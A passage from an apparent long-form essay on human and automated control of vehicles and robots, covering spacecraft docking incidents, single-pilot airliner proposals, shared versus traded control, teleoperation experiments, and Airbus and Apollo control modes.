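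The operator also mentioned that the pilots could only accept everything the system did or cancel it. They could not keep its choice of airport and fly the approach themselves, or choose the runway and let the system fly. The landing was successful, but air traffic controllers misunderstood what was happening on board. A design that let conscious pilots take over some of the system's tasks would have been more useful to this crew.

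### Docking by hand

In spacecraft, people most often take over during docking, when two vehicles must meet slowly and precisely. On 25 June 1997, Vasily Tsibliyev, commander of the Russian space station Mir, was steering an uncrewed Progress cargo ship towards the station by remote control. Progress normally docked automatically using Kurs, an expensive Ukrainian radar system. The Russian space programme wanted to know whether a cosmonaut could dock the ship with two joysticks and a television picture from the approaching ship.

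An earlier attempt in March had failed because of a bad picture. Engineers suspected interference from the Kurs radar, so they had it switched off for the second test. This left Tsibliyev without measurements of distance and speed. He had to judge both from the size of Mir on the screen, against a background of clouds, while two crewmates looked for the ship through the windows.

The size of an approaching object on a screen is a poor guide to its distance until it is almost too late to brake. For an object closing at speed v from distance d, the image grows each second by a fraction of about v / d. At 3 metres per second and 600 metres away, that is 0.5% per second, which nobody would notice. At 60 metres it is 5% per second, which is obvious, but only 20 seconds remain before impact and a heavy cargo ship brakes slowly. Tsibliyev braked too late, and the ship struck a solar panel and punctured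 the hull of the Spektr module. The crew had to cut through cables in the hatchway before they could seal the module off.

The test removed the radar along with the automation, so Tsibliyev had much less information than the automatic system would have had. It was therefore not a fair comparison between a person and a machine, and it provides little evidence of how well a cosmonaut would have done with distance and speed on the screen.

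On 6 June 2024, during the first flight of Boeing's Starliner with astronauts, five of its 28 small manoeuvring thrusters failed as it approached the International Space Station. The commander, Barry Wilmore, took manual control. He later told Ars Technica that the spacecraft responded sluggishly and that for a time, after the fourth failure, it could no longer control its motion in every direction. The flight rules called for breaking off the approach, but Wilmore was not sure that Starliner could get home safely.

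Wilmore, the commander, could keep Starliner roughly in place by hand, but manual control relied on the same failing thrusters as the computer. Mission control asked him to let go of the controls so that engineers could restart the thrusters. They recovered four of the five that had failed, and Starliner then docked automatically, a little over an hour late. Wilmore's flying gave the engineers time to solve the problem. This worked because a spacecraft holding its position beside a station can wait while people on the ground think, whereas an airliner in a stall cannot.

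NASA's human-rating requirements, the standards a spacecraft must meet before it may carry astronauts, still call for the crew to be able to control the flight path and attitude by hand. They allow an exception during ascent through the atmosphere, where a pilot's steering could overload the vehicle. Landers get no such general exception, even though Apollo commanders steered through a computer when landing on the Moon and the next landers will be far more automated. The requirement covers only the ability to fly by hand, so a lander may still make every landing automatically. A manual mode is useful only if the crew can see the ground and their remaining fuel well enough to use it, as the Mir collision showed, and if they practise.

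### One pilot in an airliner

NASA insists that astronauts be able to take over, but some aircraft manufacturers want fewer airline pilots available to do so. European rules require two pilots on every commercial jet, and long flights carry extra pilots so that the crew can rest. Under a proposal called extended minimum crew operations (eMCO), one pilot would fly alone during part of the cruise while the other slept. A more radical idea is to have only one pilot for the whole flight.

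Supporters of eMCO argue that automation has made cruising easy enough for one pilot. A working paper submitted to the Assembly of ICAO, the United Nations civil aviation agency, says that eMCO would improve crew composition and fatigue management on long flights. Dubois, in *Dassault Mulls Single-Pilot Operations In Cruise*, reports that the company hopes to cut costs and free up cabin space in its business jets. Airbus has gone further and proposed two freighters to FedEx, according to Aviation Week's *Single-Pilot Operations Are Under Increased Scrutiny*. The A350 would have one pilot in the cockpit during quiet parts of the cruise, and the A321 would start with two pilots and later gain approval for one. In AIN's (2024) comparison of the manufacturers, Boeing seemed far less committed.

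Pilots already fly alone for short periods, so the proposal would extend an existing practice. European guidance lets one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully. But under eMCO, one pilot would fly alone for two to two and a half hours, while the other would probably sleep in a bunk outside the cockpit.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as flying with two pilots throughout. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, combined earlier research, interviews, a survey of pilots and experiments in two airliner simulators. Many of their findings concern the time condition:

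| Event | Time that matters |
| --- | --- |
| Sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet | Both pilots have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness to put on a mask |
| One pilot becomes subtly incapacitated | A colleague in the next seat takes 90 seconds on average to detect it |
| The sleeping pilot wakes | Grogginess, called sleep inertia, can impair thinking for up to 35 minutes |

In the first case, the sleeper has to wake, understand the alarm and find the mask in as little as 15 seconds, and Rutten and colleagues could not say whether this is feasible. In the second, nobody is in the next seat, and Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation as well as a colleague can. A member of the cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but a pilot who collapsed would go unnoticed for seven and a half minutes on average, and a cargo flight may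 have no cabin crew.

Sleep inertia is the hardest of these to design around. The whole emergency on Air France 447 lasted four minutes and 23 seconds, about an eighth of the 35 minutes. The captain returned to the cockpit within a minute of the copilots' first call, but was still too late. A fixed recovery period would not help much in an emergency, because most pilots in the simulator found it difficult to exclude a newly woken colleague from decisions.

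Some experimental results were better for eMCO. Crews who had to end a rest period early showed no measurable effect of sleep inertia, and they dealt with an engine fire as well as other crews. But there were few participants, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. Fatigue was a clearer problem for the pilot left alone. In 80% of crews, pilots reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. In another experiment, a lone pilot dealing with a medical emergency chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew discovered the mistake only when the other pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together.

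A lone pilot also has to stay strapped in for the whole period, which lasted 150 minutes in the experiments, while healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between toilet visits on average.

EASA concluded that equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits, which is a weaker finding than that eMCO is dangerous. It now plans to focus on a "Smart Cockpit" that monitors the pilots' alertness and reduces their workload, and to see whether it improves safety with two pilots before considering fewer. The manufacturers had not given Rutten and colleagues details of the systems they are developing, so nobody outside those companies could judge how much of the second pilot's work the new equipment would do.

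Pilots' unions and other aviation workers oppose the idea outright. In the International Transport Workers' Federation's December 2026 press release, *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, Jason Ambrosi of the US pilots' union ALPA gives three reasons for a second pilot: two people check each other's work, share the load when something goes wrong, and can replace each other. Another ICAO working paper objects that no models exist for estimating the risk of having only one pilot at the controls outside emergencies.

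The unions have jobs to protect, but their three reasons closely match the gaps that Rutten and colleagues found. A second pilot makes a crew more likely to understand an unfamiliar failure, but the unions overstate their case when they treat that understanding as guaranteed. On Air France 447, two pilots failed to recognise a stall, as did a third who joined them later. The accident also supports the unions, since the one useful correction during the climb came from the pilot who was not flying.

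The two sides also disagree about what eMCO is for. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues that it is a way to stretch the legal limits on flying hours. Rutten and colleagues assumed that the limits would stay the same, so they expected no economic benefit from changing them, only costs for equipment and training. Yet they define eMCO as a way of extending flight time with the minimum crew. Airlines have little reason to buy the equipment unless it lets them carry fewer pilots on long flights, so there will probably be pressure to relax the limits.

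On present evidence, the pilots are right about existing airliners. Better automation could change that, but it would have to handle both a pilot's collapse and the kind of failure that disconnects an autopilot. Garmin's Autoland shows that a small aircraft in working order can land safely when its pilot may be incapacitated. An airliner with that ability would make a pilot's collapse much less frightening. On Air France 447, the pilots were healthy, but the autopilot disconnected because it had lost reliable airspeed readings. Rutten and colleagues treat a working autopilot as a precondition for flying alone. A manufacturer would therefore need to show that the automation can keep flying through such failures for as long as the second pilot takes to wake up and think clearly.

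### The Citation exemptions

In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration withdrew permission for one pilot to fly certain older Cessna Citation business jets. The aircraft are certified for two pilots, but since 1984 FAA exemptions had let suitably trained people fly them alone. The decision came during the argument about airliners and at first seems to support the unions.

The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) gives two main reasons for rescinding the exemptions. The first is that training schools had broken the conditions of their exemptions. Inspectors found incomplete records, flight training done in ground devices that the exemptions did not allow, and improper tests, some with falsified paperwork. The FAA refused or withdrew the exemptions of 13 of the 14 holders in one category of school. The second reason is that,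 over 18 years, the exempted jets had about twice the accident rate of other Citations when both flew with one pilot.

Both groups in that comparison flew with one pilot, so it cannot show what a second pilot adds. The FAA had approved the other Citation models for one pilot from the start, given the right equipment, and they may still fly that way. In October, Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, described the figures differently, saying that the exempted flights had more than twice the accident record of two-pilot operations, according to AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026). If the FAA has data for that comparison, it did not include them in its notice.

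The rate is also per aircraft, not per hour flown. If the exempted jets flew 200 hours a year and the others 100, twice as many accidents per aircraft would mean the same risk per hour. If the exempted jets flew less than the others, the gap in risk per hour would be wider than the FAA's figure. Nobody can tell from the notice which is the case, and two industry groups have questioned the data. Ryan (2026) reports in *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* that one of them, Citation Jet Pilots, has filed freedom of information requests for the data.

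The accident figures are therefore of almost no use for highly automated airliners. They come from decades-old designs, often flown by private owners, and the difference they show is between two groups of aircraft that both had a single pilot. Poor training or the aircraft themselves could explain that difference.

In 1984 the FAA granted the first exemption partly because no data specifically showed that it would reduce safety, and the agency expected the flights to supply data. It took more than forty years to reach the opposite conclusion. EASA has instead asked manufacturers to demonstrate equivalent safety first, which is the better order when an aircraft carries hundreds of people.

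The FAA also blames the way it had set up the exemptions. Schools held the exemptions that pilots used, but had no further involvement once a pilot left with a signed logbook. The FAA distinguishes this from exemptions granted to airlines, which remain responsible for their pilots. This weakness would therefore matter less with eMCO, though an airline's procedures for waking and briefing a resting pilot would need checking just as much as a school's paperwork did.

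Single-pilot flying may return to these jets. Ryan (2026) reports in *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path* that Bedford is willing to consider extra training combined with approved modifications to the aircraft. The FAA would then have to decide whether a particular combination of cockpit and training lets one pilot safely fly an aircraft originally designed for two.

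## Shared control: person and machine acting at the same time

In their 1978 report, Sheridan and Verplank distinguished between trading and sharing control. A person and a computer trade control when they work on the same task at different times, and share control when they work on it at the same time. Most aircraft takeovers are trades. When the King Air landed itself near Denver, for example, Autoland took over all control from the pilots.

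Shared control is meant to prevent the out-of-the-loop problem by keeping the person involved throughout. For example, a driver keeps both hands on the steering wheel while a motor nudges it towards the middle of the lane.

### What counts as sharing

Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018), in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, found that researchers working on cars, surgical robots and brain-controlled wheelchairs all used the term "shared control", often without defining it. They define it as a person and a robot acting together in a single cycle of perceiving and acting, on a dynamic task that either could do alone "under ideal circumstances".

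A warning light that comes on when a car drifts out of its lane is not shared control under this definition, because only the driver steers. A handover between a pilot and an autopilot doesn't qualify either, because they take turns.

Some military aircraft are aerodynamically unstable, so a computer has to make rapid corrections while the pilot steers. Although pilot and computer are both active all the time, Abbink and colleagues exclude this stability augmentation from shared control because no pilot could make those corrections and the aircraft cannot fly if the computer fails. They include a joystick that pushes back when the operator steers towards an obstacle, provided the machine could also have steered around the obstacle by itself.

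The definition relies heavily on the phrase "under ideal circumstances", because Abbink and colleagues include powered exoskeletons and robotic prostheses, whose users often could not do the task unaided. The definition is clearest for steering, where a person and a computer can do the same job.

A driver and a vehicle can also share control of one part of a task and trade control of another. For example, the driver may share steering with a lane-keeping system that applies forces to the wheel, and trade speed control with adaptive cruise control, which manages the distance to the car in front.

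Abbink and colleagues add three axioms:

- Each party should perceive directly how the other is changing its intended action, without waiting to see what the vehicle does.
- Sharing does most for safety where conditions can quickly go beyond what the designers planned for. It does most for performance where human ability is the main limit and the robot makes up for it.
- Researchers should test a system outside the conditions it was designed for as well as inside them.

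Calling these axioms is generous. The claim about safety is a hypothesis, and an experiment could show it to be false.

### Mixing two commands

The simplest way to share control is to average the two commands. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, give the usual formula, which in slightly different symbols is

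u = (1 − a) × u_human + a × u_robot

where u is the command that reaches the vehicle and a is the robot's share, between 0 and 1. Engineers call this input mixing or blending.

Shared control works well when the person's commands and the machine's commands deal with different parts of the problem. In experimental systems for heart surgery, the robot moves the instruments in time with the heartbeat while the surgeon works from an image in which the heart appears still. The robot adds its corrections to the surgeon's movements, and the surgeon does not need to feel the corrections.

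Mixing can fail badly when both parties have good but different plans. Suppose a vehicle is heading for a rock. The person steers left (+1), the robot steers right (−1), and a is 0.5. The result is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, so the vehicle drives straight into the rock, although either party alone would have missed it.

Other values of a don't help much. In this example u = 1 − 2a, so if missing the rock takes a command of at least 0.6 in either direction, a must be at most 0.2 or at least 0.8, which gives one party at least 80% of the control. Averaging is safe only when every command between the two is also safe, which isn't true when an obstacle lies between them.

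The two control sticks on Air France 447 had a similar problem. The A330's computers add the sticks' signals, so one pilot pushing forward and the other pulling back can cancel each other out.

One remedy is to stop averaging the person's and the machine's commands when they conflict. *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot whose operator can squeeze a grip button to replace the blended command with their own. The software still limits speed and force, and an emergency stop overrides both the operator and the software.

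Input mixing also hides what the machine is doing. A driver who turns the wheel by the same amount twice may get two different turns because the machine's contribution has changed. Abbink and colleagues warn that people may take a long time to adapt to this, and that the machine has final control. They still recommend input mixing for brain-controlled wheelchairs because many users cannot push on a control.

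### Sharing through the hand

Haptic shared control, named after the sense of touch, combines forces instead of commands. A motor pushes on the steering wheel or stick while the person holds it, and the vehicle goes wherever the wheel points. The motor can act like a spring that pulls the wheel towards the angle the machine has calculated. If r is that angle, k is the stiffness of the spring and F is the force the person applies, then, ignoring the wheel's own resistance, the wheel settles at

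angle = r + F / k

With the rock ahead, the machine's angle is −1, so a driver who wants +1 has to push with a force of 2k. A larger k gives the machine more authority by making it harder to overrule.

Forces can cancel out just as commands can. If the driver pushes with a force of only k, the wheel sits at zero and the vehicle still hits the rock. The advantage is that the driver feels the disagreement immediately, before the vehicle has moved, and can push harder or give way if there is time.

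Surgeons already use haptic control for cutting bone. With the RIO robotic arm, the surgeon moves the tool by hand and feels resistance only when it starts to leave the planned region. ROBODOC, by contrast, mills the bone alone after the surgeon plans the cut, while the surgeon watches. Bone suits haptic control because it is rigid, so a scan made before the operation can show quite accurately where the boundary should be.

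Researchers have built a car accelerator pedal that pushes back as the driver closes in on the vehicle ahead. It uses the same sensors as adaptive cruise control. Drivers tried both in heavy traffic on expressways around Minneapolis–Saint Paul, and preferred the pedal to cruise control and to ordinary driving. The main reason was that the cruise control did not work at low speeds, and they were tired of switching it back on. A cruise control that worked down to a standstill, as many now do, would remove most of that annoyance.

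*Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Bernard, 2025) tested force feedback with 20 people steering simulated teams of drones. The drones had to stay close enough to sense one another, and the operator's hand controller pushed back when a movement threatened to break the group apart. When people steered one drone and the rest followed, feedback significantly shortened the task. When they pulled several drones towards a virtual point, feedback made the control seem more efficient but did not significantly change the time. When they steered the centre of the whole group, they found the feedback more intuitive and explored a larger area. Force feedback seems to help most directly when it concerns a single vehicle that the person is steering.

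Constant guidance can also interfere with learning. Several experiments have found that physically guiding people's hands does not help them learn a movement skill and may hold them back, because the task they practise behaves differently from the real one. A driver who always has help with steering might lose some skill even while holding the wheel. Nobody has shown whether this loss would be smaller than the loss from handing over the steering altogether.

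### Guessing what the person wants

Input mixing requires a value for the mixing weight *a*. Chen and colleagues fixed it in advance for each stage of the job. Many other systems adjust it during the task by estimating what the person is trying to do and giving the robot a larger share of control as confidence in that estimate rises.

Suppose someone is steering a robot arm towards one of two cups, and the software starts with a 50% probability for each. A person who wants the left cup is four times as likely to push left as a person who wants the right one. After one push to the left, the odds are 4 to 1 and the probability of the left cup is 80%. After two, the odds are 16 to 1 and the probability is 94%. A simple rule sets the robot's share of control to a = 2p − 1, where p is the probability of the likelier cup. The robot then gives no help when the odds are even and takes over completely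 when one cup is certain. Its share rises from 0 to 0.6 after the first push and 0.88 after the second. This is useful for someone with a tremor, or someone whose only input is a noisy brain signal, because two rough pushes are enough to get the cup.

Now suppose the person wants the right cup and went left only to avoid a bottle. They push hard right (−1) while the robot steers left (+1). The command is 0.12 × (−1) + 0.88 × 1 = 0.76, so the arm keeps moving left. If the software treats the new pushes as evidence, two of them will bring the odds back to even. But if it infers the person's goal from the arm's movement, which the robot now mostly controls, it will count the robot's own steering as evidence that the person wants the left cup.

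Farhadi and colleagues note that poor estimates lead to frustrating conflicts between person and machine. The formula shows why the worst conflicts come from estimates that are confident and wrong. Designers can cap *a* or provide an override. On brain-controlled wheelchairs, they can also detect the distinctive brain signal that appears when the user sees the chair make a mistake.

In *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026) calculate a set of possible human strategies before the task to avoid relying on a single guess. The simplest strategy is that of a person who ignores the robot, and the others are those of people who reason further about what the robot will do. During the task, the software compares the system's movement with each strategy's predictions, gives recent evidence more weight, and updates the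 probability of each strategy. The robot then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all the strategies.

In simulation, the robot performed better with this approach than when it assumed the most likely strategy was true or averaged its ready-made responses. The people were simulated too, so the result is weak evidence of how the approach would work with real operators whose behavior fits none of the strategies. The simplified form that Ascencio Trejo and colleagues use also has a familiar weakness. The robot's action depends only on the average expected human command, so it treats a person who is equally likely to swerve left or right the same as one who is going straight ahead.

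### Sampling the seafloor from shore

A robot has to guess less if the person can tell it the goal. Engineers at Woods Hole, MIT and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago took this approach in SHARC (SHared Autonomy for Remote Collaboration). An operator in a virtual-reality headset or at an ordinary computer uses speech and hand gestures to tell an underwater arm what to pick up and where to put it. The software works out the joint angles, plans a path around obstacles and shows the planned movement in a three-dimensional model of the site before the arm moves.

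*Enhancing scientific exploration of the deep sea through shared autonomy* (Phung, Billings and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial of a robotic arm more than 1,000 metres down in the San Pedro Basin, in the eastern Pacific. The arm was mounted on Nereid Under Ice, a hybrid vehicle from Woods Hole, and scientists in Chicago, Boston and Woods Hole directed it. They had the arm hold an X-ray sensor against a mat of microbes. The sensor must touch the sediment because water strongly absorbs X-rays, but a clumsy movement could damage it. The team positioned the sensor to within centimetres, adjusted its settings during the measurement, and found more iron in the mat than around it. They then used the arm to take a core sample from the mat.

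The laboratory results are more useful for judging the method. In *A shared autonomy system for precise and efficient remote underwater manipulation*, Phung, Billings and colleagues (2024) compared SHARC with a conventional controller when the picture updated only once every two to ten seconds. Novices using SHARC finished faster than expert pilots using the conventional controller. Both groups also completed more tasks and placed their samples more precisely with SHARC. According to *Shared Autonomy for Unstructured Underwater Environments Through Vision and Language*, expected task times with SHARC hardly changed even when the picture rate varied about a hundredfold.

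That pattern makes sense because a pilot working by hand needs a new picture after nearly every move, as in move-and-wait, while a SHARC user needs one mainly to choose the target and check the plan. Because it needs fewer pictures, such an arm might one day work without a cable. But SHARC changed the display and the controls as well as the division of labour, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed.

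It is also doubtful whether SHARC is shared control, because the person and the computer mostly take turns, and Phung and colleagues say that it extends supervisory control. "Shared autonomy" is now a popular label for almost any robot that needs some human help, so a good result for one kind of system is weak evidence for another.

In some settings, people will probably lose even this share of the work. *Accessible Interfaces for the Development and Deployment of Robotic Platforms* (2023) noted that fully autonomous underwater manipulation had worked only in test tanks and structured settings. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) described a shift from manual operation towards autonomy, including an arm that learns from human demonstrations and adapts to changing underwater light. Meanwhile, a project for SERDP-ESTCP, a US defence research programme, adapted SHARC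 to deal with unexploded munitions in murky coastal water by combining sonar with camera images. Because munitions can explode, there is good reason to keep the operator far away and still have a person choose what the arm touches.

### Directing an inspection in words

Language models make it easier to give a robot goals in ordinary sentences. Caissutti, Marinelli and colleagues (2025) tested this for inspecting ships' hulls in *Shared Autonomy through LLMs and Reinforcement Learning*. The operator typed requests such as "inspect the port side of the hull", and a version of Meta's Llama model turned them into structured tasks. Caissutti and colleagues limited the model to interpreting goals and summarising results, because language models can invent things and are not directly grounded in the vehicle's sensor data.

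The operator could also steer one vehicle, the leader, with a joystick. A second vehicle, the follower, had learned by trial and error to stay in formation, avoid collisions and keep a chosen point on the hull in view. It adjusted when the leader moved, so the operator's steering influenced both vehicles.

The trial used a real leader in a lake, with a simulated follower and hull. The simulation left out sensor noise and the limits of underwater sound. Caissutti and colleagues conclude that the language interface reduces the operator's mental load, but they report no measurements of load. They chose measures of the follower's performance, such as how long it kept the point in view, but left taking those measurements for later. The trial shows that the parts can work together in easy conditions.

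### Feeling a rock from orbit

An operator can name a goal in speech but can't easily describe how hard to press on a rock. In 2019 the European Space Agency's Analog-1 experiment tested whether an astronaut could control that force by touch. Robohub's *How do we control robots on the moon?* (2022) describes how Luca Parmitano, aboard the International Space Station, operated a two-armed rover in a hangar on an old Dutch air base. He drove the rover with a joystick and moved one arm with a device strapped to his hand, which also let him feel the forces on the gripper.

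The signals could take up to a second, and delayed force feedback tends to make a control loop unstable because the delay, in effect, lets the system put out more energy than it receives. If the gripper touches a rock, the astronaut doesn't feel it yet and keeps pushing. When the force arrives, it throws the hand back, the robot copies that movement late, and the swings can grow.

Analog-1 prevented this by tracking energy, which is force times speed added up over time. The astronaut's device measured how much energy the hand put in and sent that figure with each speed command. The robot measured the force it was exerting and slowed down whenever it would otherwise have passed on more energy than the hand had supplied. In the other direction, the system weakened the feedback so that the hand never received more energy than the robot had measured at the rock.

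If the hand pushes steadily with 4 newtons at 5 centimetres per second, it supplies 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 joules each second. If the rock resists with 20 newtons, the robot can advance at only 1 centimetre per second, because 20 × 0.01 is also 0.2. The arm moves more slowly than the hand, but it cannot hit the rock harder than the astronaut intended. The drawback is that the arm no longer follows the hand exactly, and the forces the astronaut feels are late and sometimes weaker than the real ones.

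Parmitano steered the robot with force feedback and completed all the sampling tasks, but nobody did them without force feedback for comparison. He also asked whether the robot could do more by itself. In an earlier experiment, SUPVIS Justin, astronauts gave a humanoid robot high-level commands, and some of them wanted more direct involvement.

The next trial therefore offered both. In the summer of 2022, the former astronaut Thomas Reiter controlled a rover 2,700 metres up on Mount Etna from a room in Catania. He could drive the rover and move its arm himself, mark places on a map for it to drive to, or have it detect and pick up rocks automatically. He often used the automatic rock-picking but was less keen on the automatic driving, apparently because it took more effort than the joystick, as can easily happen when the operator has to set up and check the automation.

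Surface Avatar, the follow-up project, extends this choice to a team of four robots commanded by an astronaut on the station. Two astronauts carried out preliminary tests in 2022. The designers have to predict which tasks will be easier at which level of automation, and longer delays should favour more automation.

None of this is clearly shared control by the strict definition either. Analog-1's energy accounting acts at the same time as the astronaut, but it can't collect a rock, so it resembles stability augmentation. On Etna, Reiter traded control with the rover each time he switched between joystick and map.

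### When full automation did better

Chen and colleagues compared full automation, human control and shared control in a mock-up of building work. A two-armed robot drilled concrete, placed brackets and fastened screws. Ten novices did each job under both human and shared control. Under human control, they moved the arms themselves through a virtual-reality headset. Under shared control, for drilling, they chose the target, brought the drill near it and withdrew it afterwards, while the robot handled the fine alignment and the drilling. Each of the three methods had 100 attempts at each job.

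In normal conditions, full automation drilled successfully in 96% of attempts, compared with 82% for mixed control and 53% for manual control. It took 15 seconds, while successful attempts took 39 seconds with mixed control and 93 with manual control. Manual control succeeded in only 3% of screw-fastening attempts. However, mixed control cut the average workload score for drilling from 61.7 to 32.9 out of 100.

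Chen and colleagues then made drilling harder by changing the light, hiding part of the target, or moving things around in the workspace:

| Condition | Success, fully automatic | Success, mixed control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 96% | 82% |
| 25% of the target hidden | 91% | 81% |
| Dim light | 75% | 80% |
| 50% of the target hidden | 56% | 77% |
| Other objects moving nearby | 42% | 74% |
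| 75% of the target hidden | 33% | 73% |

Which version is better depends on how often the holes are hidden. Suppose a fraction q of the holes are 75% hidden and the rest are normal. The automatic version succeeds 96 − 63q percent of the time and the mixed version 82 − 9q percent. The automatic version is better until q reaches about 26%, where both succeed about 80% of the time. If the robot could recognise a blocked view and call for help only then, the success rate at the same q would rise to about 90%. That estimate assumes that a person who has just been called does as well as one who was already working, which research on the out-of-the-loop problem gives reason to doubt.

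The automation was deliberately limited to fixed rules and could not replan or retry, while the operators could correct the target and try again. The 33% therefore applies only to this program, and better software in 2026 might do much better. Control in the mixed version was also only partly shared. The software can blend commands, but the person and robot handled different stages for most of the job.

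A separate test varied which stages people handled. Success was 92% when they only chose the target, 88% when they also brought the drill near it, and 72% when they did the fine alignment as well. Novices are good at finding things but poor at lining up a drill, so a designer should start by having them choose the target and leaving the alignment to the machine.

### Is sharing better than trading?

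Many supporters of shared control expect it to solve the problems of traded control. In 2018 Abbink and colleagues, who shared that hope, admitted that "solid evidence" for it was lacking. They and other researchers had mostly compared shared control with manual control, and had tested it in the situations it was designed for. Such tests can show that a lane-keeping wheel helps people stay in their lane, but not what happens when the automation fails.

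Four years later, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) debated each other in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*. They still found only a few studies comparing shared and traded control directly.

Abbink argued for haptic shared control. Evidence for this includes a 2008 simulator experiment in which the automation failed silently just before a curve. Drivers who had been sharing the steering stayed on the road, while all of those who had handed it over left the road. On a test track, people drove close past a parked car, once sharing the steering with the software and once letting the same software steer alone. They preferred sharing, even though they had to push against the wheel to correct the software's steering.

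Joost de Winter argued for traded control, pointing out that the everyday benefits of shared control are small. In one simulator study, drivers on a narrow road strayed an average of 7.4 centimetres from the lane centre with haptic help and 8.7 centimetres without. They also drove faster with the help, at 113 kilometres per hour instead of 106, which could cancel any gain in safety.

De Winter's best evidence came from a simulator study of emergency steering around a pedestrian. De Winter calculated how many collisions would occur in 1,000 emergencies if the automation worked in 99% of them and steered into oncoming traffic in the other 1%. Full automation would result in 10 collisions, strong haptic guidance in 55, and weak guidance in 228. Guidance would result in more collisions because drivers resisted correct steering or failed to add enough of their own.

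These results are compatible. In an emergency lasting a second or two, reliable automation should act alone, for the same reason that Auto GCAS flies an F-16 away from the ground. During long stretches of imperfect automation, a driver with hands already on the wheel has a better chance of catching a failure. Abbink objected that emergency systems fall outside the debate because they do what people can't. De Winter reasonably called this moving the goalposts, since a designer has to choose among all the available systems.

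Petermeijer proposed that traded control works best in simple surroundings and shared control in moderately complex ones, while in busy city centres drivers would have to switch both off. De Winter and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and expect the boundaries to move as automation improves. They have already moved a long way, and in November 2026 Fortune reported that Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million driverless rides a week on city streets. That same month, California barred the cars from freeways, which are supposedly simple roads, after several had entered a construction closure.

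The evidence on traded control has improved since 2018 but is still thin. Direct comparisons now exist, though most are short and run in simulators, and which method does better depends on how the automation fails and how much time is left. The construction study doesn't settle which is better, because its automatic robot had no supervisor ready to take over. No study has yet followed people for months as they use each method, with automation that fails as rarely as real automation does. Until one does, the claim that shared control keeps people alert and skilled remains a reasonable guess.

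## Whether manual and automatic control can be told apart

Pilots call it manual flying when they switch off the autopilot and steer with the stick. On many airliners, though, computers go on moving the wing and tail surfaces many times a second, so the pilot shares the work with them, much as a driver shares a steering wheel with a lane-keeping motor. This has led some people to argue that "manual" and "automatic" are poor labels for such vehicles. The argument has three premises:

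1. An operator's "manual" input usually reaches the engines and control surfaces through automatic control loops.
2. "Automatic" modes pursue targets that people chose and can change.
3. A two-way division is useful only if cases fall on one side or the other.

Much of the evidence for this argument comes from David Mindell's histories. Two cases, a pilot flying an Airbus by hand and the last minutes of the Apollo Moon landings, are detailed enough to test it.

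### What the stick commands on an Airbus

In an older airliner, cables and hydraulic valves connect the control column to the aircraft's control surfaces. When the pilot pulls the column back, the elevators on the tail move by a matching amount. Fly-by-wire replaces the cables with electrical signals and puts computers between the pilot and the surfaces. The computers turn stick movements into surface movements using a rule called a control law. Airbus aircraft with no serious faults fly in "normal law".

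SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws* explains that in normal law, moving the sidestick forward or back sets a load factor, which is the lift divided by the aircraft's weight and equals 1 g in steady level flight. Moving the stick sideways sets a roll rate. The computers move the elevators until the measured load factor matches the one the pilot commanded. When the pilot lets go of the stick, the commanded load factor is 1 g. If a gust then raises the actual load factor to 1.2 g, the computers lower the nose to remove the extra 0.2 g without any action by the pilot.

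The computers also help in turns. Only the vertical part of the lift holds a banked aircraft up, so in a level turn

load factor = 1 / cos(bank angle)

At 33 degrees of bank, the load factor in a level turn is 1.19. In an older aircraft, the pilot pulls back on the column to get the extra 19% of lift. In normal law the computers add it, but only up to 33 degrees. They limit the bank to 67 degrees, even if the pilot pushes the stick all the way over. At that angle the load factor would be 2.56, just above the 2.5 g that designers normally allow for in an airliner's structure. The computers also keep the nose between 30 degrees up and 15 degrees down.

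The same stick movement can command different things at different times. According to the training notes *A320 Flight Control Laws*, when the wings get too close to a stall, the stick switches from commanding load factor to commanding angle of attack, and pulling it fully back gives the largest angle the computers allow. In the last 100 feet before landing, the stick moves the elevators directly, so a pilot uses it to command load factor and then elevator position within the final minute of an ordinary approach.

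### What the Apollo commanders controlled

Mindell's *Digital Apollo* starts from the most famous case of a person taking over from a computer. An alarm sounded as Apollo 11 descended, and Neil Armstrong switched off the automatic mode and landed the spacecraft by hand. The commanders of the other five landings also took over before touchdown, though all six took over less control than this suggests.

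*Apollo Lunar Landing GN&C Lessons Learned* (Ragsdale, 2019) describes the lander's guidance programs. One slowed the lander from orbital speed to a position where the crew could see the landing site, and the next, P64, guided it towards a point 100 feet above the site. For the final phase, the commander could choose P65 ("all auto"), P66 ("auto throttle") or P67 ("all manual"). All six landings used P66.

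In P66 the commander tilted the lander with a hand controller and set its descent rate with a switch, each click changing the rate by one foot per second. The computer adjusted the engine to hold that rate. The hand controller also worked through the computer. In a chapter of NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2023), Mindell writes that the joystick "actually controlled a software program". Moving it commanded a rate of rotation, and letting go commanded the autopilot to hold the lander's attitude. The autopilot fired the small thrusters as needed. According to *LM Descent to Moon Part 6 Programming* (2016), the autopilot ran ten times a second and the program that controlled the descent rate ran once a second.

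It made sense to give the engine to the computer, because tilting the lander changes how much thrust it needs. To descend at a steady rate, the upward part of the thrust has to equal the lander's weight:

thrust × cos(tilt) = weight

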